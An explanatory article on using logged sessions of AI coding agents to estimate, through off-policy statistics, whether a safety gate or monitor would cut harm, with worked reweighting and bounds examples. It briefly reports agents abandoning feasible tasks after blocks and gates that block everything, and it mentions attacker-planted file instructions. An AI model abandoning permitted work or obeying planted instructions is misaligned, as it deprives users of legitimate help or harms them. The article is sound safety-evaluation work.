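# Can logged data show whether a more cautious AI agent is safer?

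## The question and what a log contains

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use records of decisions made one way to estimate how well another way of making them would work. Researchers have long used these methods in medicine and online recommendation. They now also apply them to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files or send messages.

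Suppose a company runs such an agent for its engineers and has records of 100,000 sessions. A session is one run of the agent on one task, made up of a sequence of steps. In 200 of these sessions, the agent did serious damage that nobody had asked for. The company is considering a gate, a check that can stop an action the agent proposes before it takes effect, and wants to know whether the agent would do less harm with it. The company would rather find out before switching the gate on because, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENT-RISK*, a live trial exposes users to the risk it is meant to measure.

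The log is the stored record of what the agent saw, what it did and what followed in each session. The logging policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chose its actions in those sessions. The target policy is the rule being evaluated. Here it is the same agent with the gate in front of its tools, and it produced none of the records. A policy's harm rate is the share of its sessions in which a defined harm occurs. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the target policy's average outcome from the logging policy's records.

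The company can run the gate over the old sessions without touching anything live and note where it would have fired. These are the counts:

| Sessions in the log | Number | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions, none gated | 100,000 | 100% |
| Sessions that ended in harm | 200 | 0.2% |
| Sessions in which the gate would have fired | 3,000 | 3% |
| Harm came after the point of firing | 160 | 0.16% |
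| Harm with no block before it | 40 | 0.04% |

The 40 harms in the last row include those in which the gate would not have fired at all and any in which it would have fired too late. The figures are illustrative, and 3% is fairly low for a gate of this sort. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial.

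The log records what the agent did in those 3,000 sessions when nothing stopped it. The company needs to know what would have happened if the gate had stopped the agent, so it can't yet assume the gate would have prevented the 160 harms.

### What the log records

Ordinary security logs record that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to open a network connection. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that a security team with such logs still has to work out what the user wanted and why the agent acted. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can therefore export the user's prompts, the approval decisions, the results of tool calls and the network requests that a proxy allowed or denied. These logs are much closer to what an evaluation needs, which is a record of the situation, the action and the result.

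Even a detailed log may not record when the harm happened. Zhao and colleagues give a toy session of four steps, in which a monitor (a second model that rates the risk of each action) assigns scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that ends the session at any score above 0.94 would act at the third step, too late to prevent harm at the second but in time to prevent harm at the fourth. If the log records only whether harm occurred, the two cases look identical, and collecting more sessions does not distinguish them. The company in the example can divide its 200 harms into 160 and 40 only because it recorded when each one happened.

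Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. Zhao and colleagues count any executed action that breaks a declared policy. Anthropic, reviewing sessions of its coding agent Claude Code, graded severity from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second scale matters because an agent that deletes a database on clear instructions has not made the kind of error a gate is meant to catch. The running example simply labels each session as harmful or not. The company's definition of harm changes every number in the table, so the company should set it before looking at the results. Otherwise, a company that wants its gate approved could pick the definition that favours the gate.

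### The forms caution takes

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines a gate as a function. Its inputs are the actions that have already had an effect, the newly proposed action, and the scores from one or more judges. Its output is one of three decisions: allow, block, or substitute another action. The definition covers most of the gates companies install, but it does not specify what happens to the session after a block, which varies considerably between gates.

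A stop-only gate, which ends the session when it blocks, is the easiest kind to study from a log. *SafeMCP* (2026) evaluates such gates on stored sessions, on the grounds that a stop only cuts the same session short. It tests its own gate live because that gate is more interactive.

A deny-and-continue gate refuses one action and lets the agent go on with the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that returns the refusal to the agent as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three consecutive denials, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and turns to the user; if no user is present, it ends the process. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex similarly interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark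 for agents that operate a computer's screen, allows a fixed number of retries from the same state and then ends the session as a failure.

Letting the agent continue after a block is preferred because even rare errors add up over a session. On 10,000 real tool calls, Anthropic's gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If errors were independent, a session with 50 checked actions would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. If the gate could only stop the session, each wrong block would throw away the session's work.

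Asking a person is another form of caution, and how strict it is depends on the person. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic gate blocked 89% of the same commands. A company that assumes asking a person prevents the dangerous action would be badly wrong about these testers.

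Finally, an agent can decline the task at the start. A refusal in words is a poor measure of safety here because the harm comes from tool calls. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that for three of the four models it tested, the safety of the text poorly predicted the safety of the calls. Unguarded agents made unsafe calls at a rate of 10.6%, usually without any refusal in the text.

One product can mix several of these forms. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 crossed the boundary of the sandbox (the restricted area in which the agent may act freely) and went to an automatic reviewer, which denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. What happens after a block therefore depends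 partly on how the agent responds, so even a complete description of the gate is not enough to predict it.

### Why harm needs a second number beside it

An agent that does nothing causes no direct harm, so any measure based on harm alone will rank the most obstructive gate first. In Ray's formal version of this point, a gate can meet a statistical guarantee on missed violations by blocking everything. He therefore pairs the guarantee with a utility loss, the probability that the gate alters an action given that the action complied with the rules.

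That measure counts single actions, but a company will usually care more about whether the task got done. *LEANGUARD* (2026) measured task completion on a benchmark of simulated customer service. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate, 70.9% with a gate that explained its refusals and 68.9% with one that refused without explanation. The drop with explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.21), but the drop without them is unlikely to be (p = 0.007). The effect also varied by model. With explanations, one small model gained 4.4 percentage points and a larger one lost 6.5. In *AgentGuard* (2026), 55 of 300 guarded runs of a coding agent lost usefulness on legitimate work, and the main problem was that agents gave up on feasible tasks after a block.

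Lost usefulness can also lead to harm. Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by constant approval requests switch to a mode with no restrictions, or write rules so broad that they have the same effect. Approval requests can't protect anyone once users have turned them off, and a log of sessions in which they stayed on will not show this problem.

A sensible approval rule therefore both limits harm and requires a minimum level of task success. In one of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues approved a gate only if the data showed that its harm rate was at most 25% and its task success rate at least 37%, each with 95% confidence. Those thresholds suit a deliberately hazardous test environment and would be far too lenient for the company in the example, but the company could use the same two-part rule with stricter thresholds. Most of what follows concerns harm, but the same methods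 can estimate task success if it replaces harm as the outcome.

### The quantity the company wants

Write *H(s)* = 1 if session *s* contains the harm and 0 if it does not, and write *P(s | policy)* for the probability that a given policy produces session *s*. The harm rate of the target policy is then

harm rate(target) = Σ *P(s | target)* × *H(s)*,

with the sum running over all possible sessions. In words, it is the average of *H* over the sessions the target policy would have produced. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, define the value of an agent in the same way, with a reward where this formula has harm.

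The probability of a session is a product of probabilities. Each step contributes the probability that the policy takes the action and the probability that the environment (the files, the servers, the user) returns the response. If the model, the tools and the users stay the same, installing a gate changes only the policy's probabilities, but this still changes which sessions occur.

A plain average of the logged outcomes estimates something else:

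harm rate(logging) = Σ *P(s | logging)* × *H(s)*.

In the example this is 200 out of 100,000, or 0.2%. It is a good estimate of how harmful the agent is without the gate. Ten times as many sessions would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the gated rate. When Zhao and colleagues averaged their ungated log, it gave the same estimated harm rate, 34.45%, for two different deny-and-continue gates. When they ran the gates live, the rates were 28.8% and 16.5%.

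Dropping the 3,000 sessions in which the gate would have fired does not fix the average. Even if all 40 remaining harms fall among the other 97,000 sessions, the result is about 0.04%, which is the harm rate only on tasks that would not trigger the gate. Engineers will still bring tasks that do trigger it, and the average leaves out whatever the gated agent does with them.

### Three conditions

Every method in this family relies on three conditions to estimate the average the company wants using the average computed from the log. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states these conditions for causal inference in general, and they need some adapting for agents.

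The log must record the action that produced the recorded result, a condition statisticians call consistency. If a network proxy silently blocks a command but the log still lists it as the agent's action, the log pairs that command with the harmless result of blocking it. Ge and colleagues add that one case must not affect another. This condition fails when sessions share a workspace and files left by one agent interfere with a later agent's work.

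Support is the condition that every action the target policy may take was also possible under the logging policy in the same situation. An ungated agent never had an action refused, so support fails completely wherever the gate would refuse an action and let the agent continue. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call such poorly covered regions "audit blind spots". They note that more sessions from the same logging policy cannot provide data on regions it never reaches (see "When the log holds no example of the cautious action").

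The log must also record every confounder, meaning anything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives a medical example, in which the data must contain all the information that clinicians used to choose a treatment. With an AI agent, an engineer might approve a risky deletion because she knows a backup exists. If the log omits the backup, it shows only an approval and no harm, which makes approving such deletions look safer than it is. The section "Hidden causes behind logged decisions" covers how this affects the estimates.

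A session has many steps, and the conditions have to hold at each of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore states the condition about confounders step by step, conditional on everything recorded before each action.

An analyst who knows the gate and the agent can check support, but cannot confirm from the log, however long it is, that there are no hidden causes. Both conditions hold automatically in a randomised study that gives every action a positive chance, as *Quantile Off-Policy Evaluation via Deep Conditional Generative Learning* (2022) notes. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) starts from that fact and examines which probabilities an organisation should choose before it begins to record. The company did not randomise the gate's decisions in its 100,000 sessions. Chance may have affected which command the agent proposed, but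 the probability of a refusal was zero every time.

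## Reweighting logged outcomes

Some cautious versions of an agent do only things that the current version already does sometimes. For example, an agent instructed to take more care may choose its safer habits more often. The log then contains examples of everything the cautious version does, but in the wrong proportions. Importance sampling corrects the proportions by giving more weight to records of actions the cautious version takes more often, and less weight to those it takes less often. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) presents several forms of it for agents that make a sequence of decisions. A gate that refuses actions is a harder case (see "When the log holds no example of the cautious action").

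### One decision

Suppose the agent has to delete some files and can either delete them directly or make a backup first. Under the logging policy it deletes directly with probability 0.8 and backs up first with probability 0.2. These are the propensities. A more careful version would delete directly with probability 0.1 and back up first with probability 0.9. The importance weight of a logged action is the careful version's probability divided by the propensity. Here is an invented log of 1,000 such decisions:

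| Action | Decisions | Harms | Propensity | Target probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete directly | 800 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Back up first | 200 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The careful version would back up 4.5 times as often, so each logged backup counts 4.5 times, while each direct deletion counts as an eighth. The estimated harm rate is

(40 × 0.125 + 2 × 4.5) / 1,000 = 14 / 1,000 = 1.4%,

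compared with a plain average of 4.2%. A direct calculation gives the same answer. Direct deletions ended in harm 5% of the time and backups 1%, and 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%.

To see why this works in general, write *b(a)* for the propensity of action *a*, *π(a)* for the target policy's probability of it, and *h(a)* for the average harm that follows it. The expected value of a weighted outcome in the log is

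Σ *b(a)* × [*π(a)* / *b(a)*] × *h(a)* = Σ *π(a)* × *h(a)*.

The propensity cancels, leaving the target policy's harm rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased for logs of any size, meaning that its average over all the logs the company might have collected equals that rate.

The cancellation requires *b(a)* to be above zero wherever *π(a)* is, which is the support condition. When this condition fails, the calculation still runs without an error. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, point out that the analyst never divides by zero, because an action with a propensity of zero never appears in the log and so is left out of the sum.

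An unbiased estimate can still be a poor one. In the example, 9 of the 14 weighted harms come from two logged decisions. One more harm after a backup would have raised the estimate from 1.4% to 1.85%. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²,

where *w* is the weight of each record. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses the same formula to detect batches in which a few samples dominate. If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of records. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 4,062.5, so the effective sample size is about 246. Roughly speaking, the 1,000 logged decisions are as informative about the careful version as 246 of its own decisions would be.

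Obtaining the propensities also takes some work. A language model writes a command as a string of tokens (words or parts of words), and the command's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Liu and colleagues build their ratios from these token likelihoods; "Predicting outcomes and combining both methods" covers how well the resulting estimates did. Analysts can instead sort actions into a few categories and fit a model that predicts which category the agent would choose. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for a health coach, with one model for its choice of tool and another for its conversational style. Categories keep the weights manageable, but the analyst must assume that two commands in the same category are interchangeable, which is doubtful for a category like "delete files".

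### A session of many steps

For a whole session, the weight is the session's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. Both probabilities contain the same factors for how the files, servers and users respond, so these factors cancel. What remains is a product with one ratio for each of the *T* steps:

*W* = *ρ*₁ × *ρ*₂ × … × *ρ*_T, where *ρ*_t = *π*(action *t* | situation *t*) / *b*(action *t* | situation *t*).

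The main advantage of reweighting is that the company needs only the two policies' probabilities for the actions in the log, not a model of its servers or engineers. But the method multiplies many ratios together, and the product can be very large or close to zero even when each ratio is close to 1.

Take a deterministic target policy, which always takes the same action in a given situation, and suppose that the logging policy takes that action with probability 0.9. A step on which the two agree has a ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A step on which they differ has a ratio of 0, and this sets the weight of the whole session to 0. A 50-step session survives with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. Out of 10,000 sessions, about 52 are left, each with a weight of about 194. The effective sample size is

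(52 × 194)² / (52 × 194²) = 52.

Suppose that the target policy's true harm rate is 0.2%. A group of 52 sessions then has only about a one in ten chance of containing a harm. The estimate is therefore zero about nine times in ten, and otherwise at least 194/10,000, or 1.9%, which is nearly ten times the true rate. These errors would average out over many logs, but the company can't average them out because it has only one log.

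*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that this pattern is general. Under mild conditions, a logged session's weight shrinks towards zero as the session gets longer, and the average stays correct only because a few extremely rare sessions have enormous weights.

How quickly this happens depends on how closely the two policies agree. The table gives the expected number of sessions left out of 10,000:

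| Agreement at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,487 | 52 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 9,044 | 6,050 | 3,660 |
| 0.999 | 9,900 | 9,512 | 9,048 |

A target policy that departs from the logging policy once in a thousand steps is easy to evaluate at any of these lengths. If it departs once in ten steps, reweighting is close to useless after 50 steps.

The same growth appears when the target policy is random. If the *T* steps in a session are independent, the variance of the weight is *Aᵀ* − 1, where *A* is the average squared ratio at one step. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives an example of this form. The effective sample size is then roughly the number of sessions divided by *Aᵀ*. In the deterministic example, *A* is 1/0.9 and *A*⁵⁰ is 194, so the effective sample size is again 10,000/194,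 or about 52 sessions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates exact variances for a small problem. They are 2.8 at 4 steps, 14.4 at 8, 256 at 16, about 73,000 at 32 and 5.8 billion at 64. Estimating the variance from 100,000 simulated sessions wrongly gave a lower figure for 64 steps than for 32, because the sessions with the largest weights are so rare that the simulation did not produce them.

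The effective sample size has the same weakness. It is calculated only from the sessions in the log, so a high value is little reassurance, although a low value reliably indicates a problem. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that, for language models, a high effective sample size shows that the estimate isn't dominated by a few records, but the log may still have poor coverage of the responses that the target policy favours. In extreme cases, the weighted quantities become too large for the computer to represent. This happened often in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), which advises strong scepticism about any conclusion drawn at that point.

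*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a treatment policy on the records of 500 patients. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. After reweighting, the effective sample size was only 1.9 patients, even though the researchers capped each step's ratio at 20.

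The effective sample size can be tiny even when a policy isn't unusual. A simpler model, trained only to imitate the clinicians, had an effective sample size of 2.46 because small departures at each step multiplied over the stay. The limit affected just 0.19% of its ratios, compared with 47% for the policy above. Pei and colleagues also cite an earlier study with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions.

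At an independent site, they instead evaluated a blend of each policy with the clinicians' own, using just enough of the clinicians' policy to limit the weights. For the three comparison policies with figures reported at that site, the effective sample size stayed above 97 in each third of the 571 patients. This is sensible, but the estimate then describes the blend. A company that did the same would learn about an agent slightly more cautious than its current one, and would still have to guess about the one it wants to install.

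### Ways to control the weights

Most variants of importance sampling accept some bias or an extra assumption in exchange for smaller weights. Per-decision importance sampling, introduced by Precup and colleagues, needs the least of either, and its estimate remains unbiased. It weights each outcome by the ratios up to the moment it occurred and drops the later ones, because an action can't affect what happened before it. If the harm came at step 10 of a 50-step session, only the first ten ratios count. In the running example, the chance that a session agrees with the target policy through step 10 is 35%, compared with 0.5% for all 50 steps, so the weight is 2.9 instead of 194. The company can use this method because its log has the time of each harm, but the method helps little with harms near the end of a session.

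Dropping ratios doesn't always reduce the variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill construct two-step problems in which it doesn't, including one where the variance is 0.12 with the full product and 0.245 with per-decision weights. This happens because of how the weighted rewards at different steps vary together. For harm, we can avoid the problem by counting only the first harm in each session. At most one step then contributes to a session's total, and the ratios from later steps only add noise, so per-decision weighting can't have higher variance than the full product.

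Self-normalised weighting, which Precup and colleagues call weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions. Suppose every session completes its task and, by luck, 60 sessions survive instead of 52. The ordinary estimate of the success rate is 60 × 194 / 10,000, or 116%. The self-normalised estimate is 100%, and it is always between 0% and 100%.

Self-normalisation introduces a bias that disappears as the log grows. With a single session, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the outcome observed under the logging policy. Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, note that the variance still grows exponentially with the number of steps in a session.

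Clipping puts a ceiling on the weights. The health-coaching paper capped its ratios at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. It treated each turn of the conversation as a separate decision and did not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value. Clipping is harmless when so few ratios exceed the ceiling. In the 50-step example, however, capping weights of 194 at 50 would reduce the estimated harm to about a quarter of its correct value. This bias is dangerous for a safety decision because clipping can only make the target policy look less harmful.

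Weights based on visit frequencies avoid multiplying ratios across steps. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, weight each situation by how often the target policy would be in it, divided by how often the logging policy was, regardless of how the agent got there. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that if these ratios and the single-step ratios are bounded, the variance grows with the square of the session's length instead of exponentially. This makes estimates more practical for 50-step sessions, though still difficult.

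Visit-frequency weighting needs situations that recur and whose description contains everything relevant to what happens next. A thermostat has such situations, but a language-model agent acts on the whole transcript of its session, and two transcripts are almost never the same. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the description of a situation includes the full history, visit-frequency weights turn back into the product of ratios. Similarly, *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) states that the variance of general-purpose methods generally grows exponentially with the length of the session unless the analyst observes states that carry all the relevant history.

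Li and colleagues show how an analyst can apply visit-frequency weights to agent logs after compressing each transcript into a short summary, such as the type of task, the permissions and the last action. A poor summary makes the result unreliable. The analyst must also estimate the weights, even when every propensity is known, and the weights are still large for situations that the target policy enters often but the log rarely covers.

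Bossens and Thomas propose a method better suited to a cautious agent. They leave out the ratios for situations in which the choice of action hardly affects the outcome. The upper limit on the variance then depends on how many steps remain in the product rather than on the full length of the session. If only 2 of the 50 steps in the example matter, 81% of sessions remain usable, each with a weight of 1.23.

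This method suits an agent whose new instruction slightly changes the wording of every command but affects the risk of only a few. The bias depends on whether the analyst picks the right steps. Reading a file can look harmless, but if the file contains instructions planted by an attacker, an analyst who drops that step removes the decision that led to the harm.

### Estimated propensities

A company that keeps its agent's token probabilities knows the propensities exactly, but estimating them from the log often gives a smaller error than using the exact values.

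The deletion example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent backs up first with a true probability of 0.2, but by chance 220 of the 1,000 logged decisions are backups. Suppose also that the agent finishes the task after 90% of direct deletions and 80% of backups. The careful version's true success rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 80% = 81%. With the true propensities, the estimate is

(702 × 0.125 + 176 × 4.5) / 1,000 = 88%.

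With the observed shares of 0.78 and 0.22 as propensities, the weights become 0.128 and 4.09, and the estimate is 81%. These weights correct for the 20 extra backups in this log, while weights based on the agent's true propensities do not.

Zhou and colleagues explain the effect in general by noting that estimating the propensities is equivalent to adding a simple outcome model, which removes part of the chance variation. In large samples, the error shrinks further if the estimated propensities depend on more of the session's history, even when the agent's actions didn't depend on it. The researchers confirmed this in simulations of a pole balanced on a cart. The benefit disappears if the estimator already contains a correct outcome model, and with visit-frequency weights, using a longer history increases the error.

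In small samples, estimated propensities introduce a bias that the true ones don't have. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on this bias that contains a factor of *C*²ᵀ, where *C* is a ceiling on the single-step ratio and *T* is the number of steps. If *C* is about 1.11 and *T* is 50, that factor is about 38,000. Estimated propensities are therefore a good choice for single decisions and short sessions with plenty of data, but the company has reason to keep the true ones for long agent sessions.

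### Rare harms

So far the problem has been how few sessions remain after weighting. Serious harms are also rare, and rare events need large samples even in a live trial with no weights at all. Suppose the company runs two policies live and wants to tell a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 20,000. It uses a test at the 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The usual formula for the number of sessions under each policy is

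*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two harm rates. It gives about 470,000. At that size the company would expect about 47 harms under one policy and 24 under the other. These few dozen harms provide nearly all the information, and the company has to run the other sessions only to find them.

If 0.5% of logged sessions remain usable after weighting, as in the 50-step example, then getting 470,000 usable sessions requires roughly 90 million logged ones. Detecting a fall from the company's own harm rate of 0.2% to 0.1% needs fewer sessions, about 23,500 per policy. If the same share remains usable, that still requires about 4.6 million logged sessions, and the company has 100,000.

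The company could use a more common outcome, such as any breach of its rules, as a stand-in for serious damage. It would then need far less data, but it would have to assume that a policy which reduces breaches also reduces serious damage. A cautious agent might well avoid many trivial breaches and still make a mistake that destroys a database. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* warns that the assumptions behind surrogates for long-term effects are strong and can be hard to verify, and the warning seems at least as relevant here.

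### A bound instead of an estimate

Before switching on a new agent, a company may care less about the best estimate than about a figure it can rely on. Thomas and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound on the target policy's performance, which the true value exceeds with a chosen confidence such as 95%. The simplest way to get one is Hoeffding's inequality:

performance ≥ average − *b* × √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*),

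where *n* is the number of sessions, *δ* is the accepted chance of error and *b* is the largest value that one session's weighted outcome could take. For unweighted outcomes between 0 and 1, *b* is 1, and with 100,000 sessions the 95% bound is only 0.004 below the average.

With weighted outcomes, *b* can be enormous. Thomas and colleagues simulated 100,000 sessions of a standard test problem in which a car has to get up a hill, with 20 steps per session. The largest possible weighted outcome was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. The largest they observed was around 316, and the average was 0.191. They compared four ways of calculating the 95% lower bound:

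| Method | Lower bound | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | Largest possible value |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | Largest possible value, but with less effect |
| Anderson | 0.055 | Largest observed value |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 | A ceiling the analyst chooses |

The first two bounds are uninformative because they are negative, and performance in this problem can't be below zero. They are so low because they have to allow for a session with a weight in the billions that happened not to appear in the data. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by capping the weighted outcomes. A cap can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The best cap in this example was about 100. They choose the cap using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a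 cap fixed in advance.

The method works when there is enough data. In a simulation built from a large company's website, the existing policy for choosing advertisements averaged 0.0765 clicks per session and a new one averaged 0.086. About 2 million simulated sessions were enough to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so collecting that much data was feasible. On the same problem, Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22.

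The company needs an upper bound on the harm rate, but capping the weighted harms would underestimate harm. It should instead use the method to put a lower bound on the share of harmless sessions. A lower bound of 99.9% on that share gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the harm rate. The bound holds even if the log lacks some of the target policy's actions, because the missing sessions count as harmful.

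A valid bound may still be far too loose to use. If all 52 survivors from the 10,000 sessions of 50 steps were harmless, the formula of Thomas and colleagues would guarantee only that at least 46% of the target policy's sessions would be harmless, so the harm rate could be as high as 54%. The company can get a tighter bound in this artificial case because the chance of agreement is the same at every step, which makes the 52 survivors equivalent to 52 live sessions of the target policy. With no harm in 52 live sessions, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 5.6%, which is still 28 times the 0.2% rate of the company's current agent.

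Analysts who find such bounds too loose often turn to the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing log and measures how much the estimate varies between them. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) proposes two bootstrap methods for off-policy evaluation that need less data but give only approximate bounds. That trade-off can be reasonable for common outcomes, but simply resampling the log is dangerous when harms are rare. If the 52 surviving sessions contain no harm, every new sample contains none either, and the bootstrap interval for the harm rate runs from 0% to 0%.

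## Predicting outcomes and combining both methods

Reweighting uses only the outcomes that occurred in the log, so it works badly when few logged sessions resemble what the target policy would do. The main alternative, which statisticians call the direct method, is to predict outcomes. An analyst uses the log to fit an outcome model that estimates the chance of harm for any action in any situation, then averages the model's predictions over the actions the target policy would take.

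### Predicting one decision

Write *ĥ(s, a)* for the model's predicted chance of harm after action *a* in situation *s*. With *n* logged situations, the direct estimate is

(1/*n*) × Σ_i Σ_a *π(a | s_i)* × *ĥ(s_i, a)*.

In the deletion example, the model could be the two observed harm rates, 5% and 1%, which give the same 1.4% estimate as the weights. In a real log, every deletion involves different files and instructions, so the model has to generalise from similar cases. Because this method uses no large weights, its estimate varies little from one log to another.

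Jiang and Li (2016) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that predicting outcomes with a model too simple for the problem gives a biased estimate, and that the data generally don't show how large the bias is. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) add in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* that an ordinary fit gives the most weight to whatever is common in the log. In the deletion example, 80% of the records are direct deletions, but the careful version would back up first 90% of the time. An analyst who knows the target policy can reduce this problem by giving its actions more weight in the fit.

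When harms are rare, a bad model can look accurate and be easy to accept. In the company's log, a model that predicts "no harm" for every session is right 99.8% of the time, but it would estimate a harm rate of zero for any gate.

### Predicting a whole session

For a session of many steps, the model has to predict what would happen if the target policy made all the later decisions, but the log records only what happened when the logging policy made them. Fitted Q evaluation deals with this by working backwards. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced the method to check from logged data whether a new policy would satisfy safety constraints, such as keeping a simulated racing car in its lane.

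Let *Q(s, a)* be the chance of harm from now to the end of the session if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows the target policy. The analyst first fits a model of *Q* for the last step, using the recorded harms. For each earlier step *t*, the model learns to predict

*y_t* = *H_t* + Σ_a *π(a | s_{t+1})* × *Q̂(s_{t+1}, a)*,

where *H_t* is 1 if the first harm occurs at step *t* and 0 otherwise. The second term is zero if harm has already occurred or the session has ended. The backward version for sessions of fixed length appears in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020). Le and colleagues instead repeat the regression over all the steps at once, starting from an arbitrary guess and using each round's predictions as the next round's targets.

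Suppose the agent lists a folder at step 1 and deletes files at step 2, and that in one logged session it deleted them directly and caused harm. When fitting the model for step 1, the analyst sets that session's target to 1.4%, the predicted harm if the careful version took over at step 2, rather than using the harm that occurred.

Predicting outcomes avoids the long products of ratios that make reweighting unreliable. Jiang and Xie (2025) give a simple case with one recurring situation and two actions in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. The logging policy chooses between the actions at random, and the target policy always takes the first. Over 50 steps, only about one logged session in 10¹⁵ matches the target policy at every step, so reweighting is impractical. But 10,000 sessions contain about 250,000 examples of the first action, enough to learn what it does.

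The advantage depends on situations recurring, so the analyst again needs a summary of the AI agent's transcript that leaves out nothing important. Even with a good summary, no model can learn from an ungated log how the agent responds to a refusal.

### How prediction errors add up

Each regression in fitted Q evaluation learns from the predictions of the one before, so it inherits their errors and adds its own. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) derives a bound of this form for its own variant:

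error after round *k* + 1 ≤ *γ* × (error after round *k*) + new error,

where *γ* is a number below 1 that determines how much of the old error carries over. Over many rounds, the total can approach the new error divided by 1 − *γ*. If *γ* is 0.98, that is 50 times the error of a single round.

Without such shrinkage, errors add up over a 50-step session. If the model overestimates the chance of harm by 0.01 percentage points at every step, the estimate for the session is about 0.5 points too high, which is two and a half times the company's harm rate of 0.2%.

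A more flexible model doesn't always prevent this. Jiang and Xie explain that fitted Q evaluation can fail even when the family of models contains the correct *Q*. The family must also be able to represent the target of every intermediate regression, a condition called Bellman completeness. An analyst can't easily confirm that this condition holds for a model that reads transcripts.

The analyst can also fit a simulator, a model of how the files, servers and users respond to each action, and run the target policy inside it. Errors build up in a simulator too, because a slightly wrong response leads the agent into a slightly wrong situation, where the simulator may have little data. A simulator doesn't add information that the log lacks. When the predictions are linear in a fixed set of features, *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation* shows that fitted Q evaluation and a model of the environment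 give the same estimate.

### Combining predictions with weights

A doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For one logged decision with situation *s*, action *a* and outcome *H*, the estimate is

Σ_a′ *π(a′ | s)* × *ĥ(s, a′)* + *ŵ* × [*H* − *ĥ(s, a)*],

where *ŵ* = *π(a | s)* / *b̂(a | s)* and *b̂* is the analyst's figure for the propensity. The analyst averages this over the log. The first part is the direct method. The second measures how wrong the model was on the action that the agent actually took, and weights that error by how much the action matters to the target policy.

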